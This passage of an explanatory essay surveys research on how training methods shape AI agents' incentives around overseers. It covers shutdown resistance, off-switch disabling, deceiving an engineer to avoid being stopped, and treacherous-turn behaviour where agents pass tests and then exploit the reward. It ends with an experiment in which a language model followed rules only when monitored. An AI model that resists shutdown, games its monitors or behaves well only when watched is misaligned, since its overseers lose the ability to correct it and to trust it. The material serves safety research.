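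In a causal influence diagram, the override rule is a node that affects the rewards. An agent can gain from responding to the rule only if two paths lead from the rule to the same reward, one through the agent's policy and one that bypasses the policy. If the paths first meet at an action, the agent can gain by influencing that action. If they first meet at a later state, it can gain by steering towards a different state.

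Maximising total reward creates both incentives, because the total reflects every effect of the policy. Q-learning and Sarsa with chosen actions create neither, because they implicitly assume a world where the rule doesn't affect rewards. Sarsa with executed actions creates only the incentive to steer, because it ignores the possibility of an override in the current step.

Ignoring overrides isn't always desirable, because an agent that doesn't learn to avoid its overseer also doesn't learn to avoid damaging itself. This is why, in other experiments in the paper, the agents that left an off switch alone also drank whisky that made their later actions erratic.

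### The simulation-oversight experiment

Langlois and Everitt designed a small test in which all these differences show up. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality. It gets its choice 90% of the time and lands in the other state 10% of the time. It then completes the task as intended, exploits a flaw in the reward, or aborts:

| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
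| In simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| In reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Whenever the agent reaches reality, the overseer first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, she stops the agent and it loses 3 points. Otherwise she lets it act. She doesn't check what it is about to do in reality.

Each method settled on a definite policy. The returns follow from the payoffs, without discounting:

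| Method | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Sarsa with chosen actions | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Sarsa with executed actions | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest completion, for comparison | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

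The Q-learning agent's table gives exploiting a value of 3 in reality and 1 in simulation, so choosing reality appears to be worth $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$. But the overseer stops the agent every time it reaches reality, so the choice is actually worth $0.9 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times 1 = -2.6$.

The agent doesn't learn from being stopped, because the update uses the executed action. When the agent chooses to exploit but the overseer aborts, the update records the loss of 3 points in the entry for aborting. The entry for exploiting changes only when the overseer lets an exploit through. This occasionally happens during training because the agent takes a random action 10% of the time, so with three actions available, the simulated run avoids the exploit about one time in 15.

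The agent trained by Sarsa with executed actions has the same entries for exploiting. But it estimates the value of choosing reality using the abort that would actually follow, which gives −2.6. Choosing the simulation is worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.6$, so the agent stays in the simulation, where nobody intervenes. It has learned to avoid the overseer but not to behave in a way she would accept.

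The evolution strategy compares whole policies, so it can discover that behaviour in the simulation affects what happens in reality. If the agent is going to exploit in reality, completing the task in simulation loses it 1 point in the 10% of episodes that land there, which lowers its average reward by 0.1. In the other 90%, it gains 3 points instead of losing 3, which raises the average by 5.4. Exploiting in reality then earns 0.9 more on average than honest completion would. The agent behaves well in simulation because that gets it permission to act, and exploits in reality because the overseer doesn't check its actions there. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that cooperates until it is able to stop. The agent's policy is just a table of probabilities, so this behaviour doesn't require planning or deceit.

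All 100 training runs of each method produced the same policy, with a probability above 99% for every action listed. The methods with Q tables started out with honest completion because of the way they broke ties, and were earning close to 2 before they learned a policy that earned less. The evolution strategy found the best-scoring policy but needed far more training data.

Langlois and Everitt argue that the lowest-scoring agents may be the best ones to have. These agents exploit the flaw in front of the overseer, so she can see that the reward is wrong and fix it, whereas an agent trained with the evolution strategy passes every check. This argument is persuasive as long as the override works. An agent that ignores overrides will exploit the flaw for real as soon as nobody stops it, so its openness helps only if the overseer acts on what she sees.

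### How far the result extends

The convergence proofs cover agents that store a separate number for every state and action. They also require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, and random exploration doesn't guarantee this when someone else decides which actions happen. If the overseer had blocked every exploit in reality, Q-learning would never have learned that exploiting in reality gives a reward of 3. So a very thorough override can affect what a Q-learning agent learns by preventing it from trying some actions. Evolution strategies search locally, so they can miss the best policy in larger problems.

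The diagrams also have limits. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model so that the agent's decision affects the world only through a separate node for the possibly overridden action, which makes it clearer that the agent can't observe the override before it chooses. It also warns that these diagrams are reliable only if the rules governing everything except the agent's decisions stay fixed when other rules change. Simulation oversight appears to break this condition, because the override in reality changes with the agent's policy in simulation. But the results for each algorithm are also supported by the update equations and the experiment.

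The methods also map only loosely onto outcome-based and action-based training, because maximising total reward and Q-learning both use later results but create different incentives. With a one-step horizon, $\gamma = 0$ and the term containing $a'$ disappears, so Q-learning and the two versions of Sarsa become the same method. None of them then gives the agent an incentive to steer towards less oversight. In the simulation-oversight example, however, a one-step agent would still exploit the flaw in both places, because exploiting it earns 1 point more than completing the task. The agent would behave well only if the overseer approved more of completing the task than of exploiting the flaw.

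### Recording the chosen or the executed action

Q-learning ignores overrides only if its update uses the executed action. Langlois and Everitt point out that a developer could instead record the action the agent chose. Q-learning then treats an override as part of the environment's response and learns to account for it. It can do this fully only when the override depends on what the policy does in the current state, not when an overseer tests the policy in a different state.

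Engineers who build safety filters for robots also have to decide whether to train on the action the agent chose or the one executed after filtering. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, which estimates values, on the executed action, because that action produced the result. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) recommends that on-policy algorithms store the chosen action. Both can be right, because estimating an action's value is a different task from adjusting the policy that chose it. The 2024 paper also warns that an agent trained behind a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it.

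In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared four ways to record an agent's action for training when a safety filter can replace it: the chosen action, the chosen action with a penalty for triggering the filter, the executed action, and both the penalized chosen action and the executed action. On a simulated drone, averaged over five algorithms with ten runs each, the chosen action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action seemed to help only when the filter moved an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. It made performance worse when the filter substituted a random safe action.

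The penalty helps because a filter can replace a slightly unsafe action and a very unsafe one with the same safe action. Both then earn the same return, so training favors neither. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this "action aliasing". A penalty that grows with the size of the correction steers the policy away from actions that trigger the filter.

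Engineers want a drone to learn not to trigger its safety filter, because the filter calculates which movements are safe and the drone can't manipulate the result. But rewarding a system for not triggering a filter also rewards it for finding cases the filter misses, as with the tampering detector that Uesato and colleagues tried. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter.

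### What this implies for language models

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients (*Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, 2026), the kind of update that reinforced slanted summaries in the bridge example. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, in a small problem where the override favored whichever actions the policy made less likely. REINFORCE behaved unlike all the other methods and scored the lowest, at −0.54, compared with −0.46 for the three methods with Q tables and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. They left a precise account of its behavior to future work.

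The formulas still support some inferences. Suppose the assistant can send its draft to the newspaper or save it, and the filter stops 80% of attempts to send. Sending earns 1 if the draft gets through and 0 if the filter stops it. Saving earns 0.5.

If the log contains the chosen action, sending earns an average of $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$, so training favors saving. The model should therefore learn what works in the actual environment, which includes its overseer. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this for policy gradients, provided that the filter doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. *FAITH* (2026) uses the same arrangement so that a robot's policy can adapt to interventions.

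By the same arithmetic, the assistant can also gain from disguise. If it can send the draft under a misleading subject line that the filter stops only 20% of the time, sending earns 0.8 on average, which is more than saving earns. If training counts rewards over many steps, it also favors moving to situations where the filter is weaker. So logging chosen actions should create both of the incentives that Langlois and Everitt describe, just as maximising total reward does.

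There is an exception when the overseer bases her override on a separate test, as in the simulation-oversight example. The log then records the point the agent gains by exploiting in simulation, but doesn't link that exploit to the loss in reality. With a separate entry for each state, a policy-gradient agent should end up avoiding reality and exploiting in simulation, like Sarsa with executed actions. If the developer also logged the overseer's test run and credited it with the reward earned in reality, the log would link the two, and training could teach the agent to behave well only in the test. Developers who let test results affect a model's reward should probably consider this risk.

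If the log contains the executed action, the result depends on whether the developer corrects for the override. A standard correction, importance sampling, weights each logged action by $\pi(a \mid s)/\dot\pi(a \mid s)$. In the newspaper example, each draft that gets through counts five times, to make up for the four that the filter stopped. Sending then has a value of 1, and training favors it as if there were no filter. The misleading subject line also has a value of 1, so training does not favor it over sending openly.

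Over several steps, using weights to correct only the current action should give the same implicit world as Sarsa with executed actions, in which the overseer can override later actions but not the current one, while correcting every action should give a world without overrides. Weighting can't recover the value of an action that the overseer always blocks, because that action never appears in the log.

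Without any correction, the log doesn't correspond to a consistent world, and what the assistant learns can depend on whether the developer subtracts the average reward from the return. Normally this subtraction doesn't change the average direction of training, for the same reason that corruption cancels out under decoupled approval. But that holds only when the actions come from the policy itself, and executed actions don't. In the newspaper example, suppose the assistant has one adjustable number per action and almost no chance of choosing to stop by itself. Training without the subtraction always shifts it from sending towards saving. Training with the subtraction favors sending whenever the assistant already chooses it more than about 56% of the time.

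Which of these cases applies depends on where the override happens. If a monitor blocks a command written by a language model, the log usually still contains the model's text, followed by an error message. The log then records the chosen action, so outcome-based training will give the model a reason to avoid the monitor if blocked commands reduce its reward. If a person or another program rewrites the model's text before it is logged, the log records the executed action.

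Developers see a milder version of the second case even without an overseer, because the software that generates text often doesn't sample from exactly the distribution that training adjusts. *Beyond Precision* (2026) traces one mismatch to rounding differences between the programs used for generation and training. Importance sampling corrects it in principle, but developers usually cap or drop extreme weights to keep training stable, which brings back some of the bias.

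Another mismatch arises when the sampler rules out unlikely tokens, much as a filter rules out forbidden actions. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed training software and published recipes, and found that 7 of the 55 entries that disclosed their sampler left the mismatch uncorrected. It also reports single runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Final entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its choices, was 3.63 with the mismatch and 0.54 when the learner's probabilities were adjusted to match the sampler. The run with the mismatch used importance weights, which fits the inference that weighting can't make up for actions that are never logged.

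## When does the choice decide whether an agent resists shutdown?

An agent trained on outcomes can gain much more by avoiding a shutdown than by avoiding a safety filter, because a filter blocks one action while a shutdown cancels every reward that would have followed. Suppose the assistant runs a simulation of the bridge overnight on the council's computers. It gets 10 points if the run finishes and none if the engineer stops it. She stops half of all runs at midnight because a colleague needs the computers. Before starting a run, the assistant can disable her stop command, but it loses 1 point for doing so.

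| What training compares | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Real results | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Results as if nobody ever intervened | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| The engineer's approval of each action | Her score for starting the run | Her score for disabling the command |

Training on real results favors disabling the off switch when the chance that the overseer stops a run, times the value of the task, exceeds the reward lost by disabling the switch. If disabling it loses a tenth of the task's value, the agent would do so whenever the overseer stopped more than one run in ten. An update that ignores overrides, such as Q-learning on executed actions, favors leaving the switch alone however often the overseer uses it. Both methods learn from results, so training on outcomes doesn't by itself determine whether an agent resists shutdown.

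Approval with a one-step horizon also leaves the question open. The 10 points arrive too late to count, so the result depends on the engineer's score for the disabling step. If she recognises the step and disapproves, training teaches the assistant to leave the switch alone. But she might approve it without recognising it if the assistant describes it as clearing old scheduled jobs. She might also understand the step and still approve, if she scores actions only by how much they help the simulation finish. Her forecasts would then be 9 and 5, and her approval would recreate the incentive that the short horizon removed.

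### Safe interruptibility

An agent can avoid interruptions without disabling its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator, who only wants to keep the robot dry, then has to shut it down and carry it inside. If half its trips earn nothing, carrying is worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort.

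Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, so that it doesn't look like part of the task. Let $\pi$ be the agent's own policy and $\pi^{INT}$ the policy that the operator imposes, such as stopping all movement. Let $I(s)$, between 0 and 1, say how far situation $s$ calls for an interruption, and let $\theta_t$ be an upper limit on the probability of interrupting at time $t$. The agent then acts according to

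$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{INT}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Roughly, the agent is safely interruptible if $\pi$ still ends up as good as the best policy for a world where nobody will interrupt it again. This has to hold for any choice of $I$ and $\pi^{INT}$, with some schedule that raises $\theta_t$ towards 1. The schedule has to be slow enough that the agent still gets to try every action.

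An agent that maximises reward in the presence of interruptions fails this test. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can earn 0.9 points per uninterrupted step, or 1 point if it also visits a state where an interruption would cost it a point. With a discount rate of 0.5, the totals without interruptions are 1.8 and 2. If the operator interrupts at least half the time in that state, the larger total falls to at most 1.75, so the agent earns more by avoiding the state.

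Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that standard Sarsa isn't, though a small change to its update rule fixes this. They also prove that an idealised agent, one that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible. Nobody could build that agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. They left open whether methods that search directly over policies can be safely interruptible.

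The guarantee assumes that the designer has specified the right reward. If the engineer stops the assistant because its reward encourages something harmful, a safely interruptible assistant will resume the harmful behavior as soon as she lets it continue. It also won't prepare for a stop. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that has to pause at 2 a.m. every night. Ideally, it would put its work in order first, but they suggest that getting it to do so may need a completely different solution.

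### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this problem. An agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step, for up to 100 steps. A cell in a narrow corridor stops it half the time, and it then stays there losing points until the episode ends. The agent can take a longer path to step on a button that disables the interruption. It earns the most by pressing the button, but the researchers wanted an agent that would ignore it.

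Another of their worlds contains a bottle of whisky. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards the agent often moves at random and struggles to reach its goal. Langlois and Everitt trained four methods on simplified versions of both worlds:

| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with chosen actions | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with executed actions | Yes | No |
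| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Every method behaved correctly in one world and incorrectly in the other, because an algorithm that ignores overrides does so whether a supervisor or a drink causes them. The result for Sarsa with chosen actions was also less stable than it appears in the table, since individual runs switched between strategies.

With Q-learning, a designer can get the right behavior in both worlds by recording the agent's chosen action when whisky interferes and the executed action when a supervisor interferes. To do this, the designer has to know in advance which interference is damage and which is oversight.

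The protection is also easy to lose by accident. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) trained a Q-learning agent that earned 10 points for every step it spent in one cell of a grid. A simulated person sometimes pressed a button that interrupted the agent and moved it away. When the presses began only after training, the agent never disabled the button and earned 5,655 points per trial. When the presses occurred during training, the agent learned to go to the button, disable it and return to the cell, which earned 9,945 points per trial.

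This probably doesn't contradict Orseau and Armstrong's proof, though it appears to. The update presumably recorded the actions the agent chose, so being moved counted as part of how the world works, and disabling the button prevented the move.

To remedy this, Riedl and Harrison connected the interrupted agent to a simulation in which it kept earning reward until its body was back at work. In their tests, the agent then left the button alone. They do not prove that it always would, and the method fails if an agent can inspect and change its own wiring.

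### Paying the agent for being stopped

A more direct remedy is to compensate the agent for the reward it loses when stopped. If the assistant receives $c$ points whenever the engineer stops a run, leaving the switch alone is worth $5 + 0.5c$ points. Disabling it is worth 9 points, so the assistant does better by leaving it alone if $c$ exceeds 8. But if $c$ exceeds 10, the assistant gains by getting itself stopped.

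Utility indifference is a proposal for setting the compensation exactly. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse it alongside several alternatives. Let $H = 0$ mean that the human asks the agent to shut down and $H = 1$ that they don't. The agent has a normal reward $R^N$ for its task and a separate reward $R^S$ for shutting down when asked. The compensation is the difference between what it expects in the two cases:

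$$f = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0]$$

Adding $f$ whenever the human asks for shutdown gives an expected total of

$$P(H{=}1)\,\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H{=}1] + P(H{=}0)\big(\mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H{=}0] + f\big) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H{=}1]$$

The probability of a request no longer appears in the agent's calculation, so the agent gains nothing by changing that probability. Before any request arrives, it plans as if none will come. For the overnight run, it compares 10 with 9 and leaves the switch alone, as Q-learning does.

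But an agent that plans as if nobody will stop it also has no reason to keep its off switch working. Suppose a software update breaks the stop command, and repairing it would lose the assistant 1 point. The assistant again compares 10 points for doing nothing with 9 for the repair, and leaves the command broken. If deleting the command would free memory and gain the assistant half a point, it compares 10.5 with 10 and deletes the command. Carey and Everitt point out that utility indifference gives an agent no incentive to preserve equipment it needs only for shutting down. The agent also has no reason to avoid handing its work to programs that won't stop when it does.

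A variant called causal indifference fixes part of this. The agent plans both for a world where the shutdown request comes and for one where it doesn't, but ignores its own influence over which one occurs. It therefore has a reason to stay able to obey the request and to avoid creating programs that can't be shut down.

An overseer who trains the assistant on approval could give a high score for repairing the switch, but only if she thinks of it.

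### Obeying a request that never comes

An agent can obey every request to stop and still avoid shutdown by making sure that nobody asks. Suppose the assistant falsely tells the engineer at 11 p.m. that the simulation is almost finished. If this halves the chance that she stops it, the average run is worth 7.5 points instead of 5. Training on results therefore favors the lie, even though the assistant has never disobeyed her.

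Carey and Everitt define "shutdown instructability" to rule this out. It has three conditions:

- **Obedience.** The agent shuts down if the human asks. In symbols, $P(S{=}0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H{=}0)) = 1$, where $S = 0$ means that the agent and any programs it has created have shut down. The "do" means that the request is set by hand, so an agent can't pass by preventing requests.
- **Vigilance.** The human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them in expectation, and the agent's behaviour must ensure that this is always so. The expectation depends on the human's information and on how the agent actually behaves, so someone who trusts a false message may fail to be vigilant.
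- **Caution.** Shutting down must not leave the human worse off on average than a neutral baseline. Without this condition, the assistant could become the only one who knows the password to the council's files, and a vigilant engineer would then have good reason not to stop it.

An agent that meets all three can't harm the human on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks and an obedient agent stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. If $U$ is the human's utility and $U_{S=0}$ is what it would be after a shutdown, then

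$$\mathbb{E}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$$

The guarantee covers the overall effect and doesn't rule out every kind of manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

Utility indifference can fail the vigilance condition. In one counterexample, a human is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to continue, and asks for what they want unless the agent manipulates them. A manipulated human sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they want. Manipulation also raises the agent's normal reward, so an agent that plans as if no request will come chooses to manipulate. It then obeys whatever the human says. The human's average utility is −1/4, worse than if the agent had shut down. Causal indifference leads to the same policy.

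The agent in this example manipulates the human for the ordinary reward, and would do so even if this didn't help it avoid shutdown. The missing shutdown request is a side effect. Similarly, a chatbot that flatters people because flattery keeps them talking might make them less inclined to turn it off.

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to the three conditions. The algorithm meets them by construction, but vigilance and caution are defined by what is truly good for the human. A developer who could specify that could have the agent pursue it directly and would have much less need for a shutdown command. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or penalising actions with large side effects.

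Training on approval doesn't ensure that the overseer stays vigilant either, because she also gives the scores and may score the false message highly if it reassures her.

### Making an agent neutral about how long it runs

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues (2025) try to change shutdown incentives while still training on results. They want agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a productive hour to a wasted one, but would have no preference between a productive hour and a productive day.

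For the overnight run, the agent would consider each length separately. Disabling the switch would leave it 1 point worse off if the run ends at midnight, and also if the run lasts until morning, when it would get 9 points instead of 10. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent of this kind would plausibly not use resources to change how long it runs, and so wouldn't use them to resist shutdown.

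The training method for such agents uses a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same episode length. Suppose a good performance earns 1 point, or 0.9 if the previous episode had the same length. Over two episodes, an agent that performs well and always chooses the long episode gets 1.9 points. One that performs equally well but chooses by coin toss repeats its choice half the time and averages 1.95. Training therefore favors choosing between lengths at random while doing well at whichever length comes up. Simple agents in gridworlds learned to do both.

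*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models. Four models answered questions in a setting unlike their training, where they could pay to influence when a shutdown would happen. The paper reports that models trained with the new reward did this 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained with a conventional reward. The difference was 17 to 27 points in a follow-up test where influencing the shutdown would gain little. This is encouraging, but making a choice in a question-and-answer test is very different from working as an agent with access to its own controls.

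In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects to what an agent loses by being neutral. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as a neutral agent ignores that its actions affect how long it runs. In one of his gridworld examples, an agent can finish after two steps with one coin, or press a button that delays shutdown and lets it collect more. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins it could collect.

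That example also shows that a neutral agent won't necessarily leave the switch alone. It may delay shutdown half the time when doing so requires no sacrifice. The hope is only that it won't give anything up for a delay. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise the loss of performance and accept it in exchange for safer shutdown behaviour. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown.

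### Would most trained agents avoid shutdown?

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue that an agent is likely to resist shutdown under certain assumptions. They suppose that training gives the agent a goal, which is a reward function it tries to maximise. Many goals can fit the same training data. For example, an agent trained on a video game where the coin was always at the end of the level may have learned to go for the coin or just to reach the end. Krakovna and Kramar assume that all the goals that fit are equally likely.

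They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move on to states that it never saw in training. The agent can visit the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some of the others repeatedly. Suppose a goal gives 5 points for shutting down and 0.4 for each step in a particular room. With a discount rate of 0.9, staying in the room forever counts as 10 visits, worth 4 points, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, staying is worth 50 points and shutting down 0.4, so the agent stays. The agent saw neither state in training, so the swapped goal fits the training data as well as the original.

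If there are $n$ such rooms, every goal that favors shutdown can be matched with $n$ different goals that don't. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine rooms, that is at least 90%.

The proof works only if the agent's discount rate is high enough that a room it can revisit counts more than once. For an agent that cared only about the next step, the room would count at most once, and the proof would give no reason to expect the agent to avoid shutdown. This supports training with short horizons, but only if the resulting system's goals are equally short-sighted, which training doesn't guarantee.

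Thorstad's main reply is that the goals are not equally likely. He asks what you would do if you found an unattended pet albino snake. You have probably never faced this, but you have learned that stealing is wrong, so you would walk away. The number of other things you could do with the snake makes little difference to your choice. Modern AI systems also learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases. A model that has learned to honour requests in familiar situations may well honour a shutdown request in an unfamiliar one.

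Thorstad is right that counting possible goals is a poor way to predict what training will produce, and Krakovna and Kramar include the assumption that these goals are equally likely among those they would like others to relax. But the way a model generalises from training could also lead it to resist shutdown. If it has learned from thousands of tasks that unfinished work earns no reward, it might try to finish the task in a new situation too. Thorstad allows that it could be worth including more shutdown requests in training. Whether the model resists shutdown then depends on what training taught it, which researchers have to test.

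### Tests on language models

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, first reported the best-known tests of shutdown resistance in 2025. As Thorstad describes the work, by Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen models solved a series of maths problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

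Those models were told to solve the problems but not given any instruction to allow the shutdown. When they were told to allow it, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over everything else.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were still ambiguous. According to Thorstad, they told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to request the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models were told that the shutdown would delete them and replace them with a more capable system. A strong drive for self-preservation doesn't easily explain these results. A simpler explanation is that the models were trying to finish their assigned task and didn't treat the shutdown as something their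 users wanted.

An agent may also not know who is giving it an instruction. If it obeys any text telling it to stop, an outsider can easily sabotage it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by letting models check a digital signature on each request. The researchers inserted requests at different points in recordings of agents at work and tested seven models, collecting 63,000 responses. Overall, models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of tasks in a computer terminal, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

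The terminal tasks also included unsigned requests and requests planted in files the agent was reading. The agent should keep working when the request is planted.

| Model | Didn't stop, signature available | Didn't stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
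| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance seems to be caution about who is asking. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of unsigned requests to stop but complied with every request whose signature it could check. Only one planted request stopped it. Training Fable 5 to obey unsigned requests might make it easier to sabotage.

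Caution doesn't explain every failure to comply, however. In the sessions with real developers, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was valid. The models' stated reasons included putting the task first and being nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its token budget, which included an explicit instruction to stop, as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish what caused the behaviour.

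We would expect a model rewarded for finishing tasks to put the task first, but these tests can't show that training on outcomes caused this tendency, because they compare finished models whose training differed in many ways. They also mostly test whether a model obeys, and provide little evidence about whether it would repair a broken shutdown switch or discourage someone from using it.

None of these studies compares language models trained on outcomes with ones trained on actions. Cullen and colleagues varied the training, but both of their rewards depended on results. The nearest comparison is DeepMind's Camera Dropbox experiment with small agents, where blocking the camera kept the episode from ending and MONA's agents didn't learn to do it. But the approval used to train them came from a policy that already solved the task properly. To match that overseer, the engineer would have to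 never give a good score for disabling the switch.

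## Do language models come to believe and want what their training rewarded?

Suppose the engineer manages never to give a good score for disabling the switch. The assistant then learns to leave the switch alone, at least while she is scoring, but it could do so for several reasons. It may have a habit of not interfering with stop commands. It may care about her being able to intervene. It may be pursuing high scores and have worked out that disabling the switch earns a low one. Or it may have a long-term goal of its own and expect her to retrain it if she catches it tampering. All four assistants earn the same scores, so the scores don't favor any of them.

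Krakovna and Kramar call the goals that fit a system's training rewards its "training-compatible goal set". The differences between these goals may matter only after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that systems that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different results in deployment if their motives differ. If the engineer stopped scoring, the assistant with the habit of leaving the switch alone would probably keep doing so, while the one with its own goal might disable the switch.

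Unlike a Q-learning agent, which only behaves as if nobody will intervene, a language model starts reward training with information about oversight. Its earlier training text includes many descriptions of tests, logs and monitoring, and it encounters more clues during reward training, such as the typical phrasing of test questions.

A one-step horizon can stop training from rewarding the assistant for using this knowledge to raise a later score. The assistant still has the knowledge, though, and as Ngo argued, it may still think long-term.

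### A model that complied only when watched

*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on this problem. The paper defines scheming as behaving as developers intend under training or evaluation and pursuing other goals when unobserved. Earlier experiments mostly produced scheming by showing a model examples of deception or by explaining its situation in a prompt. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues tested whether scheming could arise from training that did neither.

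They started with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, and gave it four traits that they thought ordinary training might plausibly produce:

1. It aims to give as much help as possible to all users over time, and values its own continued operation only as a means to that.
2. It weighs rules by their consequences and doesn't follow them for their own sake.
3. It acts on realistic probabilities instead of worst cases.
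4. It knows how oversight works.

The first three traits came from 11,298 synthetic documents that resembled ordinary web text and asserted these values without mentioning monitoring. The researchers then trained the model on 718 examples of it carrying out tasks. Only 100 dealt with oversight, and 80 of these formed matched pairs. In each pair, a file listed a reviewer as present in one version and absent in the other, and the model took exactly the same actions in both. The model could therefore learn what the file meant, but not to act differently because of it.

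The last stage of training was reinforcement learning in three environments. In each, a company rule required the model to give some users less help than it could. The model could open a file to find out whether anyone was monitoring the session, and a company document warned that a reviewer who found a breach could halt the deployment. At the end of each episode, the model was rewarded for following the rule and, in one environment, also for the quality of its work. Every training episode was monitored.

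Mitrani Hadida and colleagues then compared how often the model followed the rule in monitored and unmonitored sessions. The table gives the difference in percentage points, averaged over four training runs, and the share of monitored episodes in which the model's written reasoning treated oversight as a reason to comply.

| Company rule | Gap before → after | Reasoning about oversight before → after |
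|---|---|---|
| Sell every customer the Pro plan, whatever they need | 10 → 95 | 11% → 99–100% |
| Skip the code checks for users who don't pay | 1 → 61 | 2% → 97–99% |
| Pass biology and cybersecurity questions to a weaker model | 18 → 43 | 26% → 92–99% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model followed the sales rule in about 10% of monitored conversations and in none of the unmonitored ones. Afterwards, it nearly always upsold customers when a reviewer was present and recommended the cheaper plan when none was. In a typical example, it reasoned that the free plan would suit the customer, but that a reviewer might take the model out of service, and every future visitor would then lose its help.

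The model's motive was benign, and many people would prefer its unmonitored behaviour. But the company had trained it to follow a rule, and it did so only under supervision. Standard safety benchmarks detected some changes, including lower honesty under pressure, but the researchers doubt that these would have led a developer to discard the model.

The control was the same base model with only the 100 examples about oversight. After the same reinforcement learning, it showed no gap in two of the environments. In the sales environment its gap ranged from 6 to 39 points, compared with about 95 for the model with the implanted traits. The researchers think this control was still learning to obey the rule everywhere. So neither knowing about oversight nor reinforcement learning was enough to produce the effect.

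### Why the reward couldn't tell the difference

Consider two policies for the sales job. One always sells the Pro plan, and the other sells it only when a reviewer is present. The average reward of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = P(\text{watched})\,R_{\text{watched}}(\pi) + P(\text{unwatched})\,R_{\text{unwatched}}(\pi)$$

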